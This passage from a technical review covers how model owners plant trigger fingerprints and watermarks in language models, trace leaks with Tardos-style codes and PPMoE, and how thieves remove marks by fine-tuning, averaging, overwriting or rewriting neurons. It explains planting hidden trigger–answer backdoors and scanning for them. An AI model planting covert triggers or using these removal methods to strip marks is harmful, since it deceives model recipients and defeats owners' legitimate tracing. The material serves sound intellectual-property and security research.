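The choice of answer matters more than the precautions, but both help. Nasery and colleagues then planted 24,576 triggers in the same model without a loss in performance they consider significant, whereas earlier methods could plant a few hundred at most. On three other models they report a relative loss of about 5 per cent, or three points on a score of 60, which a developer competing on test results might not accept.

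Sensible answers also make accidental matches more likely. Since the owner picks each answer at random from *k* candidates, an unrelated model's favourite token will be the right one at most once in *k* times on average. For *M* triggers and a threshold of *m* matches, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With *k* = 3, 60 matches out of 100 would happen by chance at most once in 1.5 million tests, and ten out of ten at most once in 7,000. The actual rates should be much lower, because most of the unmarked models that Nasery and colleagues examined gave the chosen answers a probability far below 10 per cent.

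Many services generate text with some randomness, so the owner may want to ask each question several times. Repeating a question also makes a chance match more likely. If an unrelated model gives the chosen answer 1.4 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one match in ten attempts is 13 per cent, and the owner has to account for this when setting the threshold.

### Edited facts

Fine-tuning adjusts many weights over many steps to teach the model a few answers. Model editing, a technique for updating facts a language model has learned, directly calculates a change to a small part of the weights. Several groups have used it to plant triggers. *EditMF* (2025) inserts invented facts, and *FPEdit* (2025) inserts pairs such as "MODEL OWNER" and "MICROSOFT". *EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical questions that have many correct answers.

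In EditMark, a trigger might be a request for five random integer solutions of (*x* − 10)(*x* − 100) < 0. The 89 whole numbers from 11 to 99 are all solutions, which gives 89 × 88 × 87 × 86 × 85, or about 4.98 billion, ordered lists of five. That is slightly more than 2^32, so each 32-bit payload can have its own list, and four questions can carry 128 bits. Every list is a correct answer, so the response looks ordinary to an onlooker.

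To plant the answer, Li and colleagues work on one layer in the middle of the model. The question reaches this layer as a list of numbers *k*, and the layer's table of weights *W* turns it into an output *Wk*. They calculate which output *v* would lead the model to write the chosen list, and then look for a change Δ to the weights such that

(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v* and Δ*K*₀ = 0

*K*₀ contains the inputs that reach the layer when the model draws on knowledge the owner wants to preserve. The second condition puts the change at right angles to those inputs, so the layer's outputs for them stay exactly the same. Brown and colleagues used the same geometry when they removed the gradient from their weight mark. Li and colleagues repeat the calculation up to three times, partly with noise added to *k*, so that the model will still give the answer after small changes to it.

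Writing 32 bits took less than 15 seconds on each of five models with up to 8 billion weights, compared with nearly two hours on average for fine-tuning. With 128 bits, the average scores on four groups of tests each rose by half a point or less. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B scored 67.0 per cent with the mark and 67.3 without it.

An unmarked model that solves the inequality will also seem to carry a payload, so the owner again needs spare bits or a separate check. The payload should look random, because the all-zero payload corresponds to 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, which an unmarked model might write.

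### A mark confined to one subject

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) use a whole domain as the trigger instead of fixed questions and answers. In most of their experiments, that domain is the French language. When the marked model answers a question in French, it skews its choice of words slightly, in a way that only the owner can detect.

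Gloaguen and colleagues borrow the signal from a common text watermark. Before each new token, the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Normally the software that runs the model applies the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues instead use a copy of the original model to calculate the probabilities it would give with the green tokens boosted, and train the model to reproduce those probabilities on French text. On other text, they penalise every probability that rises above its original value. Since the probabilities always add up to one, none can fall unless another rises, so the penalty discourages any change.

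To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 1,000 questions in French, joins up the answers and computes

*Z* = (*ĝ* − *γ*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)/*n*)

where *ĝ* is the share of green tokens in the answers, *γ* is the share expected by chance and *n* is the number of tokens. (Gloaguen and colleagues also include a correction to the variance.) Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that 51 per cent of the tokens in the answers are. In a single answer of 200 tokens, this is only 0.3 standard errors above chance. In 1,000 such answers it is nearly nine. The whole test costs about 20 cents at the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.

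Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. The average score over eight tests stayed the same for two models and fell by one point for the third. On the French test, all three did worse, by one to three points. Gloaguen and colleagues call this negligible, but one would expect a small loss in every model if the mark distorts the model's French, and the loss affects only French speakers. The smallest model also lost six points on a programming test, which Gloaguen and colleagues blame on the general fragility of small models.

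The mark also appears in some answers outside its subject. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that nearly 35 per cent of answers to questions from a different area showed a signal that should occur by chance in fewer than 1 per cent. This leakage helps a thief work out the skew and cancel it.

### The backdoor objection

To the model's recipient, a trigger mark is a backdoor that ordinary testing will not reveal. *Have You Stolen My Model?* illustrates the danger of backdoors with an image classifier in a self-driving car. An owner can promise that the triggers only identify the model, but the recipient cannot check this without the trigger set, which the recipient could also use to remove the mark.

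Some triggers are easier to defend than others. Li and colleagues contrast their method with backdoors, and a correct solution to an inequality is less alarming than an unrelated reply such as "hedgehog". But it is still a planted response to a secret input, and the same editing technique could plant a false answer. A watermark that skews the model's French changes the wording more than the content. The objection is weakest against a faint pattern in the weights, because no input triggers it.

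A recipient may also find the triggers while scanning the model for backdoors planted by an attacker. Nasery and colleagues describe several scanners. One checks the vocabulary for tokens that make the model's next token abnormally predictable. If it enters the first token of a planted trigger, the model may write out the rest. Another searches for inputs that change the answers to many harmless questions. Such scanners mostly find backdoors that work on a wide range of inputs. These backdoors resemble scrambled-text triggers more than they resemble sentences that each produce one slightly unusual word. A recipient who finds a trigger cannot tell whether the owner or an attacker put it there, so the prudent response is to remove it.

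A thief who runs the model as a service can look for the triggers among the incoming questions instead. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by giving a smaller version of GPT-5 both ordinary questions and triggers and asking which were part of an ownership test. It detected scrambled-text triggers and their answers, with false alarms less than 3 per cent of the time. It did not detect the French questions or general-knowledge questions with planted answers, but it flagged a small share of the watermarked model's replies to them.

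### Triggers can be used only once

Whoever runs a hostile service can see any trigger sent to it. They can then block the trigger or, since they have the weights, retrain the model to answer it differently. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume, as a worst case, that every trigger becomes public and useless after one test. Adi and colleagues suggested planting several trigger sets and revealing a different one each time, but a model can hold only a limited number without losing accuracy.

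This is the main reason to want thousands of triggers. At 100 per test, a stock of 24,576 lasts for 245 tests, or fewer per recipient if each copy has its own triggers. Weight marks avoid the problem as long as the owner can download the suspect model and test it in private. A mark confined to one subject area, such as French, also lasts longer because the owner can ask new questions each time. A thief who learns the subject can refuse every question in French, but would lose French-speaking customers.

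## Marking each copy so that a leak points to its recipient

A recipient mark with a ten-bit payload can distinguish 1,000 recipients if every leaker acts alone, but a few recipients who collude can combine their copies into one that carries someone else's number.

### How three recipients can incriminate a fourth

Suppose the owner writes each recipient's number into the weights as ten faint patterns, one per binary digit, adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. Recipients 3, 5 and 6 then average their copies, weight by weight. The copies differ only in their marks, so the averaged model works as well as any of them.

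The last three bits of the colluders' numbers are 011, 101 and 110. In each of these places, two colluders have a 1 and one has a 0, so the average carries the pattern at (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or a third of its usual strength. This is still positive, so the owner reads 111. The other seven bits are 0 in all three copies and stay 0. The leaked copy therefore points to recipient 7, who was not involved.

If each bit originally had a margin of six standard errors, the three weakened bits have a margin of two, and the owner will read all three as 1 about 93 per cent of the time. A stronger mark would make this wrong answer even more likely. An owner who measured the strength of each bit would notice the weak ones and suspect three colluders, but four trios, three of which include recipient 7, would produce exactly these strengths: 3, 5 and 6; 1, 6 and 7; 2, 5 and 7; and 3, 4 and 7.

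Averaging needs no training data and hardly any computing power. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) point out in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* that one person can do it alone by posing as two or more recipients.

### Traitor tracing

Cryptographers studied this problem long before anyone marked a neural network. Chor, Fiat and colleagues (2000) examined it for pay television in *Tracing traitors*, whose first version dates from 1994. Broadcasters encrypt their programmes and give paying customers the keys, which a dishonest customer can build into a pirate decoder. If every customer has a different set of keys, the keys in the decoder identify the customer they came from. Several customers can mix their keys, however, so the broadcaster has to choose the sets so that any mixture still identifies at least one of them.

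Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, took up the same question for software, documents, music and video. Each copy carries a codeword, a string of symbols that belongs to one recipient. Colluders can compare their copies and change the places where they differ, but comparing doesn't reveal the symbols that all their copies share. The *marking assumption* is therefore that if all the colluders have the same symbol in some position, the pirated copy has it too, while in every other position they can put whatever they like.

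Recipients 3, 5 and 6 obeyed this rule and still incriminated recipient 7. The owner therefore needs codewords that colluders cannot easily recombine into an innocent person's, and such codewords have to be long. According to *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010), the length of Boneh and Shaw's codewords grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders, which made them impractical. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) reduced the growth to the square of that number and proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

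### How the owner draws the codewords

In a Tardos code, the owner picks a secret probability *p* for each position. For each recipient, the owner then independently assigns that position a 1 with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise. The owner draws the values of *p* from the arcsine distribution, whose density is 1/(π√(*p*(1 − *p*))). This distribution favours values near 0 and 1, so in about 41 per cent of positions one of the two symbols has a probability above 90 per cent.

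Fair coins would be simpler, but three colluders could defeat them. Suppose the owner gives a recipient one point for each match with the leaked copy and subtracts one for each mismatch. An innocent recipient scores zero on average. Three colluders all have the same symbol in a quarter of the positions, where they gain three points between them. In the other positions, they can choose the symbol that only one of them has, which loses them one point between them. Their combined average score per position is 3 × ¼ − 1 × ¾ = 0, the same as for innocent recipients. With lopsided coins, colluders have the same symbol much more often, and they can't change the symbols they share.

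The owner also has to give more weight to rare symbols. In the scoring rule of Skoric and Oosterwijk (2012), in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*, *p* is the probability of the symbol found in the leaked copy, and for each position the recipient's score changes by

+√((1 − *p*)/*p*) if the recipient has that symbol, or −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) if not.

In the following example, A and B have colluded and C is innocent. Each of the last three columns gives one recipient's symbol and the resulting change in that recipient's score.

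| Position | Probability of a 1 | Leaked copy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1: +1.00 | 0: −1.00 | 1: +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1: +3.00 | 1: +3.00 | 0: −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1: +0.50 | 1: +0.50 | 1: +0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1: −0.50 | 0: +2.00 | 1: −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1: +0.33 | 1: +0.33 | 1: +0.33 |
| Total | | | 4.33 | 4.83 | 1.00 |

C matches the leaked copy in three of five positions, only one fewer than A or B, but two of those matches are on common symbols and are weak evidence. Most of the evidence against A and B comes from position 2, where both have a symbol that only one recipient in ten receives.

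### How long the codewords must be

Five positions are far too few to accuse anyone. An innocent recipient matches with probability *p*, so the average change in score per position is *p*√((1 − *p*)/*p*) − (1 − *p*)√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0, and the variance is 1. After *m* positions, innocent scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √*m*. For *m* = 5 the standard deviation is 2.2, so B's score of 4.83 is just over two standard deviations above zero.

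The colluders' scores grow faster. With the arcsine distribution, the gains and losses from positions where the colluders differ cancel out on average, whatever symbols they choose. The positions where they all agree add 2/π, or about 0.64, per position of the code to their combined score. Each of *c* colluders therefore has an average score of 2*m*/(π*c*). For this to reach a threshold of *z* standard deviations,

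2*m*/(π*c*) = *z*√*m*, which gives *m* = (π²/4) *z*²*c*²

The length grows with the square of *c* because each colluder's share of the evidence shrinks in proportion to *c*, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of the length. With 1,000 recipients and *z* = 6, the chance of accusing any innocent recipient is about one in a million. The table compares the lengths from this formula with 85*c*² ln(*n*/*ε*), which *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) reports has been proved sufficient, where *n* is the number of recipients and *ε* is the chance of a false accusation.

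| Colluders | Bits by the formula above | Bits proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 1,760 |
| 2 | 355 | 7,050 |
| 5 | 2,220 | 44,000 |
| 10 | 8,880 | 176,000 |

The shorter lengths are based on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, and they give the owner only about an even chance of catching an average colluder. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues likewise found in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about a fifth as long as in Tardos's original construction is enough for typical error rates. For large groups of colluders, the theoretical minimum length is 2 ln 2 × *c*² ln(*n*/*ε*), or about 2,900 bits for ten colluders.

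A large language model's weights can hold such codewords. By the rule of thumb for faint patterns, writing 8,880 bits into a billion weights with a margin of six changes each weight by only 0.02 standard deviations. Codewords are harder to store with trigger marks, because the model has to learn an answer for every position in the codeword and the owner has to reveal a trigger to read each one.

### The first recipient marks for neural networks

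In *DeepMarks*, Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) presented what they believed were the first marks to identify the recipient of each copy of a neural network. They wrote each mark into one layer by adding a term to the loss, much as Uchida and colleagues had done, and repeated the fine-tuning for every recipient.

In the simplest version, each recipient's mark is a direction at right angles to all the others. If *c* recipients collude by averaging their copies, each of their marks shrinks to 1/*c* of its strength. Chen and colleagues could easily identify three colluders among 30 recipients of a small handwritten-digit classifier. With seven colluders, any threshold low enough to catch them all also incriminated recipient 30, who was innocent.

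A second version combines these directions into codewords that make use of the averaging. Each of 31 recipients gets a 31-bit codeword with six 0s, and any two codewords have exactly one 0 in the same position. After averaging, the owner counts a position as 1 only if it is close to full strength, which happens only if every colluder has a 1 there. A recipient is cleared if the owner reads a 1 where their codeword has a 0. Each colluder shares only one of an innocent recipient's six 0s, so with five colluders at least one of those positions still reads as 1.

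Chen and colleagues tested 10,000 random groups of colluders at each group size. With groups of up to five, they identified every colluder and accused nobody else. With larger groups, they missed colluders and accused innocent recipients. The mark did not lower the accuracy of either of their two small image classifiers. Their reasoning assumes that colluders average their copies more or less equally, whereas a Tardos code makes no assumption about how colluders combine them.

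### The same triggers with different answers

If the owner can only query the suspect model, the recipient's mark has to show in the model's answers. Each recipient's copy can have its own trigger set, but the owner then has to try every recipient's triggers on the suspect model. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, instead put the same triggers in every copy and gave each recipient a different list of answers. Each trigger is one position in a Tardos code, and the code's symbols are the labels the classifier can return. Each answer from the suspect model therefore changes every recipient's score.

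They tested this on 100 copies of a network with three convolutional layers, trained to recognise the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. The 1,000 triggers were pictures of random noise. When one recipient leaked a copy, the owner needed 18 queries on average to identify them. With separate trigger sets, the owner would have needed about 600. Keeping the chance of a false accusation to one in a million takes at least six matches in a row with ten labels, and the owner may have to repeat this for all 100 recipients.

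To reveal as few triggers as possible, the owner stops when the evidence suffices. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González simulated collusions beforehand to learn how scores are distributed for colluders, *P*(col), and for innocent recipients, *P*(inn). After each answer, the owner updates a running total for every recipient:

*W* ← *W* + log₁₀(*P*(col)/*P*(inn))

The target was a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶ and a miss rate of 10⁻³, which gives thresholds of about 6 and −3 for each recipient's total. The owner accuses a recipient whose total reaches 6, which means that the answers are a million times more likely if the recipient helped to make the model than if they did not. If every recipient's total falls below −3, the owner clears the model. This took 226 or 301 queries on average, depending on the settings, because the owner has to rule out every recipient. If the 10⁻⁶ target applies to each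 recipient separately, as is usual with Tardos codes, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person among 100 is up to one in 10,000.

The marking assumption held only approximately. When two colluders averaged their copies, the resulting model gave 4.3 per cent of the triggers a label that neither copy gave. With six colluders, this rose to 5.6 per cent. The owner could still trace the leak by using more triggers. The method worked only when all the copies had started training from the same initial weights.

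Once the owner has identified one colluder and obtained the suspect model's weights, a weight mark helps find the others. Each recipient has their own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, at right angles to the others, and the owner measures how well the weights line up with it. A copy from a single leaker scores 1. If *c* colluders contribute equally, the average of their directions, (*s*₁ + … + *s*_c)/*c*, has length 1/√*c*. Each direction contributes 1/*c* to the average, so the alignment with each is (1/*c*)/(1/√*c*) = 1/√*c*.

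Four equal colluders therefore score 0.5 each. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically scores about 0.03 above or below zero, so 0.5 is about 16 standard errors above chance. In the experiments, the score was high enough to identify every member of groups of up to six colluders. Adding both marks lowered the network's accuracy from 97.64 to 97.46 per cent.

### Models that several parties train together

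The trigger marks that worked on handwritten digits, an easy task, did not carry over to larger networks. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, found that averaging just two copies of a larger image classifier destroyed most of the planted answers and left its ordinary accuracy intact. In a complicated network, the two copies' planted answers to the same trigger compete, and the averaged model often gives a third answer.

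Their own method is for federated learning, in which several data owners, such as hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own data, and a central computer, the aggregator, combines the changes and sends out new copies. Every participant therefore has a working model throughout training and could leak it. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González had found in their 2024 paper that weight marks worked well in this setting, but trigger marks lost most of their power to identify leakers.

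The aggregator in BlackCATT sees every copy, so it can rehearse collusions. When it teaches participant *j*'s copy its answers, it also averages that copy with those of a few other participants and computes a loss for each average:

*L* = loss(*j*'s answers, *j*'s copy) + *λ* Σₘ min[loss(*j*'s answers, average), loss(*m*'s answers, average)]

The second term is small if each average gives either participant's answer, so training directly enforces the marking assumption. The aggregator also adjusts the trigger pictures during training to make the different answers easier to learn.

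With 20 participants and 250 triggers, the owner could trace every tested pair of colluders at the end of training. Groups of five were harder to trace. The owner always identified at least one member with the ResNet-18 network, but failed to identify any about half the time with VGG16. Pairs who leaked a VGG16 model early were also harder to trace, and they lost little accuracy. After 250 of the 1,500 rounds, the model's accuracy was already 86.5 per cent, compared with 87.6 at the end, and the owner missed 63 per cent of colluding pairs even with the triggers from that round.

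Adjusting the triggers weakens the false-positive guarantee, which assumes that the triggers are unrelated to the labels. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues saw no false accusations at their target of one in a million, but their experiments were too small to confirm such a low rate. They therefore repeated the test with a target of 10 per cent. It accused innocent participants in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, and wrongly traced 8.4 per cent of 250 unrelated models to a participant. Both figures are within the target, although the second is close to it. Another setting of the code, which had worked best on handwritten digits, did sometimes produce false accusations. BlackCATT also requires an aggregator that everyone trusts, and so far it works only for classifiers.

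### Assembling marked copies of a language model

Fine-tuning a large language model separately for each recipient would be slow. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) avoid this with a method called PPMoE. They train a set of small weight changes once, then add a different combination to each copy.

PPMoE works on mixture-of-experts models, which include many of today's leading language models. Many layers in these models contain dozens of small networks called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token. In OLMoE, one of the models in the study, the router selects eight of the 64 experts in each layer. PPMoE hides its mark in these selections.

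By default, a recipient's codeword has 16 positions, each with one of four symbols. Every position has its own secret trigger, a rare string such as "@@#!" placed before an ordinary prompt, and every symbol has its own expert. If a recipient's codeword has symbol 2 in position 5, the trigger for position 5 makes the router pick the expert for symbol 2. Liu and colleagues choose experts that the unmarked model seldom uses at that point.

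The router and the experts stay unchanged. The marks are in the attention layers, which process the text before it reaches the router. For each of the 16 × 4 = 64 combinations of position and symbol, Liu and colleagues train an adapter, a compact table of changes to the attention weights. Training rewards an adapter for steering the router when its own trigger is present and penalises it for changing anything otherwise. To make a copy, the owner adds the 16 adapters that spell out the recipient's codeword:

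*W*(copy) = *W*(base) + Δ(1, *v*₁) + Δ(2, *v*₂) + … + Δ(16, *v*₁₆)

Here *vᵢ* is the recipient's symbol in position *i*. Adapters that work individually can interfere with each other when combined, so every other training step uses a random combination of 16 adapters. When Liu and colleagues left out these steps, they recovered only 25 of 50 codewords without error.

Training all 64 adapters for OLMoE took 1.3 hours on a single A100 processor. Making a new copy then took 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer. The 64 adapters can produce 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, different codewords.

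### Reading the codeword

With the suspect model's weights, the owner can read the codeword in two ways. One is to run prompts with each trigger, count how often the router picks each of the four experts, and compare the counts with the unmarked model's. The other is to subtract the base weights from the suspect's and calculate how much of each adapter is in the difference. This amount is close to 1 for the 16 adapters in the copy and close to 0 for the other 48. Both methods gave the correct value for every position in 50 copies of each of five models, and both identified the right recipient among 10,000.

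In a black-box check, the owner compares the suspect model's answers with those of copies it builds. It starts with the most promising symbol for each position, builds the model with those symbols and calculates how likely that model is to produce the suspect's answers. It then changes one symbol at a time and keeps each change that improves the fit. Finally, it checks whether the best candidate explains the answers better than the unmarked model does.

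Liu and colleagues report that at least 98.8 per cent of codeword positions were read correctly when the service returned only text. To trace a leak, the owner needs the whole codeword, which was correct in 234 of 240 trials (97.5 per cent). When the service also returned next-token probabilities, the whole codeword was correct in 239.

A single misread symbol can point to the wrong recipient. The symbols are drawn with unequal probabilities, as in a Tardos code, so two codewords match in any given position half the time on average. Among 10,000 recipients, a typical one has two or three others whose codewords differ from theirs in only one position. Liu and colleagues sensibly treat the black-box reading as supporting evidence and prefer to examine the weights. They found no mark in the unmarked versions of their five models, but five models are too few to establish a low false-positive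 rate.

The marked models kept an average of 96.9 per cent of their original accuracy across four kinds of task, but some lost considerably more on individual tasks. Moonlight, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent on programming problems, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent on reading comprehension. A customer would probably notice such losses.

### When PPMoE's recipients collude

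If several recipients average their copies, the amount of each adapter in the result equals the share of colluders who have it. For example, if three of four colluders have symbol 2 in some position and the fourth has symbol 0, the owner finds 0.75 of the adapter for symbol 2 and 0.25 of the adapter for symbol 0. The owner then looks for a group of recipients whose symbols match the shares found in every position, and accuses nobody if the evidence is ambiguous.

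In each cell below, the first number is the largest group in which Liu and colleagues always identified every colluder. The second is the largest in which they always identified at least one.

| Codeword | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

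The result of 100 colluders among 100 recipients is trivial, because every recipient is a colluder. The zeros are more informative. Two colluders can produce ten different combinations of four symbols in one position, and so 10⁸ in eight positions. But 10,000 recipients form about 50 million pairs, so many pairs are bound to produce the same combination.

These results are much better than a Tardos code of this length could guarantee. Sixteen positions with four symbols hold 32 bits, whereas the formula above requires 355 bits against two colluders. The difference comes from the exact shares, which are available only if colluders take a plain average and the owner has the resulting weights. Liu and colleagues did not test unequal averages, mixtures of layers from different copies, or collusion in a black-box check. They also did not test whether colluders can locate the adapters by subtracting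 one copy from another, the kind of comparison Boneh and Shaw warned about.

PPMoE also depends on the base weights staying secret, because anyone who has them has an unmarked model. The five models in the study are public, so they can only stand in for a model whose owner has never released an unmarked copy. Because the base weights are unmarked, PPMoE cannot trace a thief who takes them from the owner's servers. A mark giving the time and place, like that of Brown and colleagues, would be more useful in that case.

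### What the owner has to record

To trace a leak from a recipient's mark, the owner needs a register that links each codeword to a recipient. Boneh and Shaw speak of marking and registering each copy. For a Tardos code, the owner must also keep the key or triggers for every position and the secret probabilities needed to compute the scores. PPMoE also requires the base model and all the adapters. The owner should set the thresholds for an accusation before any leak, as Liu and colleagues do. It would also be sensible to record when and how each recipient got their copy, along with a hash of the file, a short value that in practice identifies its exact contents.

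The owner has to keep all of this secret. Colluders who knew the probabilities could choose symbols that incriminate them less, and anyone with PPMoE's adapters and base model could assemble a copy that frames a recipient. If a recipient loses their copy and asks for another, the owner should send the same file again, because a copy with a new codeword would give that recipient two different copies to average.

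### One mark for a whole organisation

Marks can distinguish copies only if the owner marked them differently. If a company with 500 employees receives one copy, a leak points to the company. The mark cannot show which employee was responsible, or whether an outsider broke in and took the file. Identifying the person requires other evidence, such as the company's access records.

The owner could give every employee or every server a separate copy, and PPMoE makes each one easy to produce. But more copies require longer codewords and make collusion easier. An administrator with access to ten of the company's servers could average ten copies without anyone's help.

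## What happens to the mark when a stolen model is altered

Most people who get hold of a model change it. They retrain it for their own use or compress it to run on cheaper machines, and some try to remove the mark. A thief can also leave the weights alone and alter the model's answers before customers see them, or use those answers to train a new model. A change that destroys a weight mark often leaves a trigger mark intact, and vice versa.

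### Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging

The damage that ordinary changes do to a faint pattern in the weights is easy to calculate. Someone who doesn't know the owner's secret signs will change the weights against them about as often as with them, so the changes add noise but leave the signal alone. If the changes have a standard deviation of *δ* and the weights have one of *σ*, the margin, in standard errors, becomes

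new margin = old margin × *σ*/√(*σ*² + *δ*²)

Halving the margin would require a *δ* of 1.7*σ*, which would wreck the model. The table applies the same reasoning to several changes, for a mark that has a margin of 12 and is embedded in 40,000 normally distributed weights.

| Change | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with *δ* = 0.1*σ* | 11.9 |
| Rounding to 16 levels (4 bits) | 11.9 |
| Setting the smallest half of the weights to zero | 11.6 |
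| Setting the smallest 90 per cent to zero | 8.0 |
| Averaging with an unmarked version of the model | 6.0 |

Rounding does little harm to the mark. If 16 levels cover the range from −3*σ* to 3*σ*, they are 0.4*σ* apart, while the mark moves each weight by only 0.06*σ*, so most weights round to the same level with or without it. But the mark makes about 15 per cent of them round to the next level, 0.4*σ* away, so the average shift is still 0.06*σ*. Averaging does the most harm because it halves the signal and leaves the noise as it was, but a thief needs a closely related model without the mark, or other recipients' copies, to do it.

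Tests on language models agree with this. Brown and colleagues misread fewer than 3 per cent of their bits after light fine-tuning. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, wrote a mark in 50 places in each of three models with 2 to 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 examples. In most places, the right key still gave a reading that ranked in the top fifth when compared with readings from random keys. The researchers took the share of such places as 80 per cent and treated the places as independent. They calculated that an owner who requires 30 of the 50 places to pass this test would recognise the copy 99.96 per cent of the time, and that the chance of naming a wrong recipient among 100,000 would be 0.007 per cent. For the smallest model, only about 70 per cent of places passed, and the chance of naming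 a wrong recipient rose to 0.2 per cent.

Guo and colleagues also detected the mark every time after storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits, except in one setting of the smallest model, where the detection rate was 84 per cent. Pruning a tenth of the neurons had almost no effect on detection. Pruning more than 30 per cent reduced detection, but the models also lost so much accuracy that a thief would have gained little.

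Trigger marks have no comparable formula, but ordinary changes mostly leave them readable too. Fine-tuning data rarely contain anything like the triggers, so fine-tuning rarely trains the model to answer them differently. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four marked models on 52,000 general instructions. The scrambled-text triggers of *Instructional Fingerprinting* still worked every time, while an older method based on rare trigger words kept 73 to 76 per cent of its answers. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most models kept their marks almost perfectly after fine-tuning on general instructions and medical conversations.

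The evidence on pruning and merging is thinner. *EmbTracker* (2026) reports tests with up to 60 per cent pruning on language models that several parties train together, and describes its marks as robust to "moderate" pruning. In *Echoes of ownership* (2026), a study of models that handle both pictures and text, the result of merging depended on how the thief had fine-tuned and merged the model. In the BlackCATT tests, averaging destroyed most planted answers on larger image classifiers. An owner therefore cannot count on a trigger mark surviving a merge.

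### Deliberate removal

A thief who has seen some of the triggers can train the model to stop giving the planted answers. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the attacker knew half of the triggers. The training eventually erased all of those but did not reliably erase the rest. Xiong and colleagues report a worse result for two earlier methods. After they trained a model to forget a single trigger, its other triggers soon stopped working too, probably because those methods reuse their answers. If every trigger leads to "hedgehog", a model that unlearns that answer for one trigger may also unlearn it for the others.

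Tests of image classifiers had already shown that a mark's survival depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, tried six known attacks on ten trigger-mark schemes. Each scheme failed against at least two, and attacks designed with knowledge of the scheme broke all ten. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022) then tested both weight marks and trigger marks in *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* and concluded that none of the schemes was robust in practice. These results are dated because they concern small classifiers and older schemes, but the criticism still applies to newer work that tests a mark only against changes not designed to remove it. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) recommends testing trigger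 marks against the methods engineers use to repair models with backdoors.

### Adding a second mark

A thief can write another mark over the first. If the first is a faint pattern, this barely weakens it, because two random patterns are nearly at right angles. In the example with 40,000 weights, the owner's mark adds 2,400*σ* to the correlation, and a second mark of the same strength typically changes that by 12*σ*. The thief would need more than 800 extra marks to halve the margin, and together they would change each weight by the same 1.7*σ* as before.

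Small layers have less room for a second mark alongside the first. According to Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, researchers first used overwriting, which adds a new mark to destroy the old one, against the method of Uchida and colleagues, which packed 256 bits into 576 numbers. Overwriting usually fails against more advanced schemes. Xiong and colleagues added five new trigger marks with different keys to each of four language models and could still read the first. Even when a second mark removes nothing, it can create a dispute about who owns the model.

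### Rewriting the weights without changing the answers

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. A thief can reorder a layer's neurons (the units that each combine their inputs into one number) or the filters in an image classifier without changing the model's behaviour. The owner's key then selects the wrong weights, so the correlation looks like that of an unmarked model.

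Yan and colleagues attacked nine published white-box schemes, including that of Uchida and colleagues, by altering the marked network's neurons without changing its output. They inserted dummy neurons, whose effects are zero or cancel out, and split existing neurons into several that together have the same effect as the original. They then shuffled and rescaled the neurons to disguise the additions. After these changes, the owner's tests did no better than chance. The attack did not reduce the model's accuracy and required no training, no data and no knowledge of the mark.

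Rewriting a stolen model without changing its answer to any input does not remove a trigger mark, because the model still gives the planted answers to the triggers.

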